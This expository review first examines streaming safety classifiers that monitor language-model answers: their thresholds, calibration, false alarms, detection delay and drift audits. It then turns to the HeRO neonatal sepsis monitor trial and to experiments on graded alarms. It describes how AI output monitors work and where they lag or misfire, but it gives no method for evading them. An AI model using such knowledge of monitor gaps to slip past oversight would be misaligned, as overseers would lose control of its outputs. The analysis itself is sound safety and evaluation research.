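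| Rule | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| One high score | 63% | 50% |
| Two in a row | 0.1% | 19% |
| Five in a row | almost none | 0.6% |

Real errors probably cluster. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so a phrase that misleads the classifier at one token is likely to mislead it at the next.

Requiring more high scores in a row delays the stop. If each harmful token independently has a 95% chance of a high score, getting five in a row takes about six tokens on average. If the chance is only 60%, it takes about 30, and the user may have read most of the harmful passage by then.

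Averaging the logit over recent tokens similarly reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the logit averages −4 on harmless text, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 0. A single harmless token crosses the threshold 2.3% of the time. The mean of 16 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a false crossing would require an error of eight standard deviations. If the text turns harmful and the logit jumps to an average of +4, the 16-token mean reaches the threshold after about eight tokens. Averaging removes less of the noise when it is clustered.

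Scoring less often also leaves fewer opportunities for error. Scoring every tenth token lowers the 63% to 9.5%, but harm can then go unscored for up to nine tokens.

### A threshold for every category

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses several of these methods. The safeguard reads the internal activations of the language model writing the answer, so it needs little extra computation. It can score every token or every tenth one. Each time, it estimates separate probabilities for 29 kinds of harm and flags the text if any of them passes its own threshold.

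They built three versions. The first treats each token's activations separately. The second passes them through a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token. The third keeps running averages of the activations h_t over several time scales:

m_t = a × h_t + (1 − a) × m_(t−1), with a = 1 − e^(−1/λ).

With λ = 10, the newest token gets 9.5% of the weight, and a token ten places back counts about a third as much.

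On one language model, the classifier without memory flagged 7.1% of harmless answers in two sets designed to provoke needless refusals, and each version with memory flagged 4.5%. Memory also raised the F1 score for detecting harmful answers from 0.815 to 0.845 with the recurrent network and to 0.858 with the running averages.

High scores also lasted longer with memory. About 93% of flagged texts had at least 50 consecutive tokens above 0.5 with the running averages, compared with 60–69% without memory. This is weaker evidence, since a running average changes slowly whether it is right or wrong.

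The thresholds suggest that these probabilities are not calibrated. For drug crimes in text answers, on the same language model, the threshold is 82% without memory, 97% with the recurrent network and 38% with the running averages. The recurrent version's threshold for unauthorised legal advice is 10%. If its probabilities were calibrated, the rule for when to act would implausibly imply that a needless stop over drugs does 32 times as much harm as a needed one does good, and that a needed stop over legal advice does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm.

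Lin and colleagues set the thresholds on held-out data, so they probably compensate for scores that run too high in some categories and too low in others. Some thresholds may also be high because any one of many tokens can trigger a stop. The paper reports no ECE, so the size of the miscalibration is unknown. An application that showed the scores to users or reviewers would need to recalibrate each category first.

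Of the harmful answers that this safeguard caught, 86% triggered it within the first tenth of their length. The test sets label whole answers, so we can't tell how often the harm had already begun by then.

### Scoring sentence by sentence

Yu and colleagues' SentGuard splits a language model's answer at punctuation marks, including commas, into pieces of about ten tokens. It holds back each piece until it has checked the text up to the end of that piece. The language model writes the next piece during the check, so the user rarely notices the delay. One check takes about 36 milliseconds, and at ordinary writing speeds this is the total delay added to the whole answer.

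A safe answer counts as a false positive if the safeguard flags it at any point, so this measure includes the false alarms that accumulate over an answer, which token-level figures miss. By this measure, SentGuard flagged 7.4% of safe answers on average over five test sets, and it caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two pieces.

Their results also show that a classifier built for finished text can wrongly flag many safe answers when it judges unfinished text. On their own test set, WildGuard has an F1 of 95.4% on complete answers, so it can wrongly flag at most about 7% of the 683 safe ones. When it runs after every piece, it flags 45% of the safe answers at some point. Checking less often than every token is therefore not enough to prevent false alarms. SentGuard's training included many unfinished answers, which WildGuard's apparently did not.

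SentGuard outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe" instead of a number, and Yu and colleagues report no calibration figures. In their main tests, they count "uncertain" as unsafe. An operator who wants fewer needless stops can let "uncertain" text through, but has no finer control.

### Recalibrating from audited samples

More calibration figures exist for classifiers that score whole texts. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found ECEs from 0.127 to 0.368. The model with the lowest ECE also missed the most harmful items. The model with the highest had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flagged far too many items. Grouping by the true answer exaggerates such gaps, as it did for the seizure detectors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its own classifier, the lowest of those it compared.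 It found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at classifying but had less reliable confidence. The paper also counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence.

An operator can correct a classifier like these without retraining it. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) add a small model that reads the classifier's internal activations and estimates the probability that its verdict is wrong under the operator's own written policy. They fit separate models, each with its own Platt scaling, for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. If the estimated probability of an error is above 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

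The estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.011 to 0.014. When the estimates were used, the share of verdicts that agreed with the policy rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, in one case from 79% to 92%. A language model judged what the policy required, and its judgments agreed well but not perfectly with human labels.

The same estimates can reveal drift before anyone has labelled new data. Sandoval and Topcu run a CUSUM test on how often the estimated chance of a correct verdict is low, and an alarm prompts an audit:

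1. Take fresh samples of traffic and label them according to the policy.
2. Refit the error estimates on some of the samples, and the Platt scaling on others.
3. Accept the new version only if it catches nearly as much harm as before the drift, and blocks nearly as little harmless text, on samples kept out of the fit.
4. If it fails, label more samples, up to a fixed budget, and then retrain the classifier itself.

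One study simulated 100 cases of drift by adding a kind of harmful material that the error estimates had not been trained on. Its drift test raised an alarm when the new material made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. Refitting restored performance within the labelling budget in 79 cases, and in 87 when only the available data, not the budget, limited the audit. The test can't detect a change that leaves the error estimates looking normal.

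Sandoval and Topcu's method scores a prompt together with its finished answer. To apply it to a streaming safeguard, an operator would need audited labels for unfinished answers. If the safeguard is meant to estimate whether the text so far is harmful, the auditors would have to mark where the harm began. If it is meant to estimate whether the finished answer will be harmful, they would have to let the model finish each answer several times.

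## How staff read a displayed risk: a heart-rate monitor for premature infants and alarm experiments

A program cuts off an answer when a text safeguard's score passes its threshold, but a number on a hospital screen has no effect until someone reads it and decides what it means. One of the largest randomised trials in premature infants tested the effect of simply showing staff such a number. Psychologists have also run laboratory experiments on how people respond to warnings that are often wrong.

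### A risk shown as a multiple of the average

Infants who weigh less than 1,500 grams at birth often get bloodstream infections in intensive care, and the first signs are easy to miss. In the hours or days before doctors diagnose sepsis, the heartbeat often becomes unusually regular, with occasional brief slowings. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* notes that obstetricians recognize the same pattern in fetuses in distress. The average heart rate barely changes, rising only from 159 to 160 beats a minute near diagnosis in the trial described below.

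Moorman (2022), in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, describes how a group at the University of Virginia measured the pattern. The standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats is low when the heartbeat is regular, but every brief slowing raises it, so a sick infant's record can look healthy. The group therefore added sample asymmetry, which compares slowings with accelerations, and sample entropy, which picks out records that are flat apart from a few spikes. A logistic regression combines the three measures into a probability p that sepsis will follow within 24 hours.

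The resulting HeRO monitor, sold by Medical Predictive Science Corporation of Charlottesville, Virginia, updates its reading every hour and plots the last five days. It doesn't display p. It displays

r = p / p̄,

where p̄ is the average 24-hour risk over all infants and hours. A reading of 1 means average risk, and the scale runs from 0 to 7.

In the trial, p̄ was 0.62%. The infants whose scores stayed hidden had 488 proven episodes of sepsis and 1.83 million hourly readings. Each episode makes at most 24 readings positive, so at most 11,712 readings, or 0.64% of the total, were positive.

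### "Three times the average" in two units

In a unit where the average risk is 0.62%, a reading of 3 means a risk of 1.9%, or one infant in 54. Suppose another unit has halved its infections, so that its average is 0.31%. The same reading there means a risk of 0.93%, or one infant in 108.

If doctors in both units want a blood test whenever the risk is above 1.5%, the first unit should test at a reading of about 2.4 and the second at about 4.8. A nurse who moves between them and keeps the same threshold will ask for too many tests or too few. Averages also change over the years. *Vital signs, demographics, and clinical events for low-birth-weight infants* (2026) reports that sepsis has become less common in these infants because of more breast milk, cleaner hands and better catheter care.

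Unlike a percentage, the multiple stays correct when every infant's risk changes by the same factor. If better hygiene halves every infant's risk, p and p̄ both halve, and a reading of 3 is still correct. A monitor that displayed 1.9% would now show twice the true risk and would need recalibration. But bedside staff must know the current average to turn the multiple into a probability, and anyone who takes "three times the risk" to mean that infection is likely will greatly overestimate the risk.

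### The trial in nine intensive care units

Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*, randomised 3,003 infants in nine American units between 2004 and 2010 and analysed 2,989. A monitor calculated the score for every infant, but staff could see it for only half of them. The researchers advised staff to visit the bedside and consider blood tests when the score rose, but they set no threshold and required no action.

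| Outcome | Score displayed | Score hidden | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator, out of 120 (main outcome) | 95.9 | 93.6 | 0.08 |
| Deaths | 122 of 1,500 (8.1%) | 152 of 1,489 (10.2%) | 0.04 |
| Deaths, birth weight under 1,000 g | 13.2% | 17.6% | 0.02 |
| Blood cultures per month | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 | 0.31 |

The monitor became known for a drop in deaths equivalent to one life saved for every 48 infants monitored, but the evidence for this is weaker than the figure suggests. The trial found no significant improvement in its main outcome. Deaths were one of four secondary outcomes, and their P value of 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for four tests. The data are consistent with anything from almost no benefit to one life saved for every 24 infants. Two of the researchers, including Moorman, held shares in the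 manufacturer, which also supplied the monitors and managed the study data, though an independent statistician did the analysis.

Most of the difference in deaths was among infants with proven sepsis, the group a sepsis monitor ought to help. Within 30 days of a first proven infection, 36 infants died in the displayed group and 61 in the hidden group, which accounts for 25 of the 30 fewer deaths.

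The trial can't show how much of the benefit depended on calibration, because it only compared showing the score with hiding it. Staff had learned to respond to rises in the score. They would still have seen those rises if the monitor had doubled every reading, so the results might have been the same. A direct test would need a third group whose staff saw the same scores on a distorted scale.

### Calibration in the infants whose scores stayed hidden

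The half of the trial in which the score was hidden is still useful for checking calibration, because a score that nobody sees can't prompt staff to order the cultures that lead to a sepsis diagnosis.

Moorman and colleagues sorted about two million readings into ten equal groups and found that the predicted risk in each group agreed well with the share of readings followed by proven sepsis within 24 hours. A later reanalysis of the 1,489 infants with hidden scores also found good agreement, and its calibration curve matched the curve for 1,022 infants from the two hospitals where the group had built and first validated the model.

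The agreement is better supported for ordinary readings than for high ones. Only about a tenth of readings are above 2, so when the readings are split into ten equal groups, nearly all of those above 2 are combined into a single point. That point could lie on the line even if readings of 2 to 4 were too low and readings above 5 were too high. The evidence also rests on 488 episodes in 348 infants, not on two million separate cases.

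A calibrated score for a rare event can seem inaccurate to the people using it. In a review of 2,384 infants at a Nashville hospital, more than 90% of those who ever had a raised score never had a bloodstream infection, and the reviewers concluded that high scores had limited ability to detect one. But a calibrated score of 5 means about a 3% risk of sepsis within a day, so about 97 in 100 such scores should not be followed by sepsis in that time.

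The Nashville figures roughly match the scale. Bloodstream infections occurred in 1.9% of all infants, in 5% of those who ever reached a reading of 2 (about 2.6 times the average), and in 9% of those who ever reached 5 (about 4.7 times the average). This is only a loose check, since the figures cover whole stays of different lengths.

### Later studies of the monitor

*Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial* (Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial and counted 974 infections in 700 infants. The death rate within 30 days of an infection was 11.8% with the score displayed and 19.6% with it hidden. Extra testing may lower this rate without saving anyone, by finding mild infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. But about as many infants had infections in each group, and total deaths were also lower with the score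 displayed. Large, abrupt rises in the score before diagnosis were less common in the displayed group too, which fits with staff acting earlier.

In a follow-up of the smallest infants at 18 to 22 months, 39.4% of the displayed group and 44.4% of the hidden group had died or were seriously impaired, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had this outcome for only 72% of the children.

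Doctors in Rotterdam combined the monitor with a blood test. Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening*, compared 515 very premature infants from the two years before the change with 620 from the two and a half years after it. If the score rose more than two points above an infant's own baseline, doctors could test for three markers of inflammation, and they gave antibiotics if the markers were high. They gave antibiotics immediately to any infant who was plainly ill.

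Ordering a blood test after a high reading is sensible even though the reading is usually a false alarm, because the test is a cheap check before any treatment. Suppose a raised marker is ten times as common in infected infants as in others. At a reading of 3, a raised marker lifts the risk from 1.9% to 16% in the first of the two units above, and from 0.93% to about 9% in the second. Staff therefore still need to know their unit's average risk to interpret the blood test.

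After the change, infants with sepsis were less severely ill, and the median number of marker tests rose from one to three per infant. The number of cultures and days on antibiotics hardly changed. Deaths within ten days of a blood culture fell from 39 in 377 episodes to 34 in 434, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no concurrent control group, and the hospital introduced a new drug for suspected sepsis in the last six months. Kurul and colleagues found that adjusting for trends in treatment slightly reduced the apparent effect on deaths.

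### Warnings that come in grades

Unlike most monitors, the HeRO monitor has no alarm. Most alarms have only two states, silent and sounding. Designers usually set the threshold low so that the alarm misses few events, which means that most alarms are false when the event is rare. People who hear many false alarms respond slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The related problem in hospitals is called alarm fatigue.

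In an experiment at the Technische Universität Berlin, 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when half the alarms were right, and 90% did so when nine in ten were right. When fewer than four in ten were right, many more participants ignored nearly all of them.

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a likelihood alarm, which has several levels, each with a different chance of being right. Only four people took part in their experiment. Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 paper, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, reported a larger test, in which 60 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for about 15 minutes. They had to order supplies, which meant doing a subtraction and typing the answer. At the same time, an automatic check on each of 100 containers helped them decide which ones to repair.

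The check gave half the participants a red alarm on 68 containers. It gave the others the same 68 alerts as 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, and 14 of the red alarms were correct. Half of each group could also open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Everyone first practised on 60 containers and heard a signal after each mistake, so they could learn how reliable each colour was.

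Without the picture, people with the binary alarm responded to about 70% of alarms. People with the graded alarm responded to 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. With the picture, both groups made equally few mistakes. The binary group checked 92% of alarms, while the graded group checked 92% of amber warnings but only 37% of red alarms, and completed more orders. Graded users also trusted their system more. Earlier studies had found no gain on the second task.

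A later experiment at the same university compared four systems. Its 60 participants did the same tasks without the picture and were told how often each level had been right.

| System | Alert level | Share right | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive binary alarm | Alarm | 43% | Responded to some |
| Three stages | Warning | 29% | Responded to some |
| | Alarm | 88% | Responded to nearly all |
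| Four stages | Lower warning | 18% | Ignored nearly all |
| | Upper warning | 50% | About half the people responded to nearly all |
| | Alarm | 88% | Responded to nearly all |
| Cautious binary alarm | Alarm | 69% | Responded to nearly all |

The cautious binary alarm did best. People using it missed the fewest faults, although it was silent for more faults than any other system. Based on the published settings, it should catch about 22 of 30 faults, and the sensitive alarm about 29. But if people ignore three in ten of the sensitive alarm's alerts, as in the 2014 experiment, they would miss about nine of those 29 faults plus the one the alarm doesn't catch. That makes about ten missed faults, compared with about eight for someone who responds to every cautious alarm.

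In both experiments, participants lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so they should have responded whenever an alert had more than a 50% chance of being right. Most did roughly that. They ignored the 18% warnings, responded to the 69% and 88% alarms, and split over the 50% ones. These results don't show that hospitals should simply raise their thresholds. Where a missed event is bad enough to put the threshold at 5%, staff should respond even to an 18% warning. The researchers do point out that in medicine a higher threshold may only delay an alarm, because illness develops over time.

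The experiments have two other limits. About 30% of containers had faults, a far higher rate than that of sepsis or seizures. The levels were also accurate by design, so the experiments show that people use accurate levels well but not how they respond to inaccurate ones.

Moorman argues for showing changing risks instead of alarms, partly because few risks have a true threshold where the danger suddenly increases. But he also credits a system at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals with reducing deaths by sending alerts through trained intermediaries. The intermediaries handle false alarms before they reach the ward, so nurses have fewer chances to tire of them.

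### How each error misleads

If staff believe the displayed numbers, numbers that run too high lead first to needless treatment, because more patients cross the threshold for treating. For a premature infant, this usually means a course of antibiotics. *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations* (2026) lists the harms, which include disturbed gut bacteria, a higher risk of chronic immune and metabolic disease, and more resistant bacteria. Even a score that seems well calibrated led to about 10% more blood cultures in the trial, so an inflated one would probably lead to more.

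The alarm experiments show that disbelief develops later, at least among people at simulated control panels. The experiments also suggest a problem that they did not test. Staff who have learned that a reading of 90% is right about 30% of the time may keep discounting readings after the monitor is recalibrated, and so treat a correct 30% as if it were 10%. A hospital that recalibrates a monitor should tell the staff who use it.

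The claim that low scores falsely reassure staff is supported mainly by reasoning rather than direct evidence. Moorman surmises that low scores in the trial prevented about as many sepsis tests as high scores prompted, because the total number of tests rose so little. If so, staff were already relying on low scores when they decided not to test, and an infant whose score was wrongly low could have waited longer for treatment.

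Correct low readings can also reassure staff too much. Suppose a tenth of readings are above 2 and average 3. If the scale is calibrated, those readings account for 30% of the hours that precede sepsis, and the other 70% have readings below 2. Similarly, in the Nashville review, 29 of the 46 infants with bloodstream infections had no recorded reading of 2 or more in the 48 hours before doctors tested them. Each low reading correctly indicated a small risk, but low readings are so common that most infections follow one. A nurse would therefore be wrong to treat a low reading as an all-clear, even if the monitor were perfectly calibrated.

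If every reading looks certain, staff can't tell which ones need checking. The Berlin experiments provide direct evidence of this, since people with one kind of alarm checked nearly all of them, while people with two kinds reserved their checks for the doubtful ones. A detector that puts almost every output close to 0% or 100%, as the newborn seizure detector did, is in effect a binary alarm, and its number doesn't help doctors decide which warnings to send to an expert.

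Grades create their own danger if they are wrong. Participants accepted 63% of the red alarms without opening the picture, which was reasonable when 88% of them were right. If only half had been right, accepting the same share unchecked would have let through about four times as many mistakes. This figure is calculated, because the experimenters never gave participants misleading red alarms.

The last error is that the same reading can mean quite different risks in different patients, which makes it hard to compare beds. The evidence is observational. Among infants whose scores were hidden, the odds of sepsis were six times as high after a reading above 2 as after a reading of 1 or less. When the analysts allowed for birth weight, age and whether the infant had a breathing tube, the odds were only 2.4 times as high. A high score partly reflects that an infant is tiny and on a ventilator,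 which the nurse already knows.

The causes of a high reading also vary. Eye drops that widen the pupils for an examination can raise the score in a healthy infant. *Cardiorespiratory signatures of necrotizing enterocolitis* describes similar changes in heart rate before a dangerous bowel disease. *Clinical correlates of a high cardiorespiratory risk score* reviewed 111 sudden rises in a newer score that adds blood oxygen to heart rate. Suspected or confirmed infection accompanied 52% of the rises. Significant clinical events accompanied 77%, but they also occurred on 50% of the comparison days. A rise is therefore a reason to examine the infant, but it doesn't reliably show what is wrong.

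Comparing each infant with its own past avoids some of this, and the Rotterdam rule does so by counting points above the infant's baseline. But a rise of just over two points can take one infant from 0.5 to 2.6, a fivefold increase, and another from 3 to 5.1, an increase of 70%. If the average risk is 0.62%, both rises add 1.3 percentage points. After the rise, the second infant's risk is twice the first's, and even before it, the second infant's risk was higher than the first's was afterwards.
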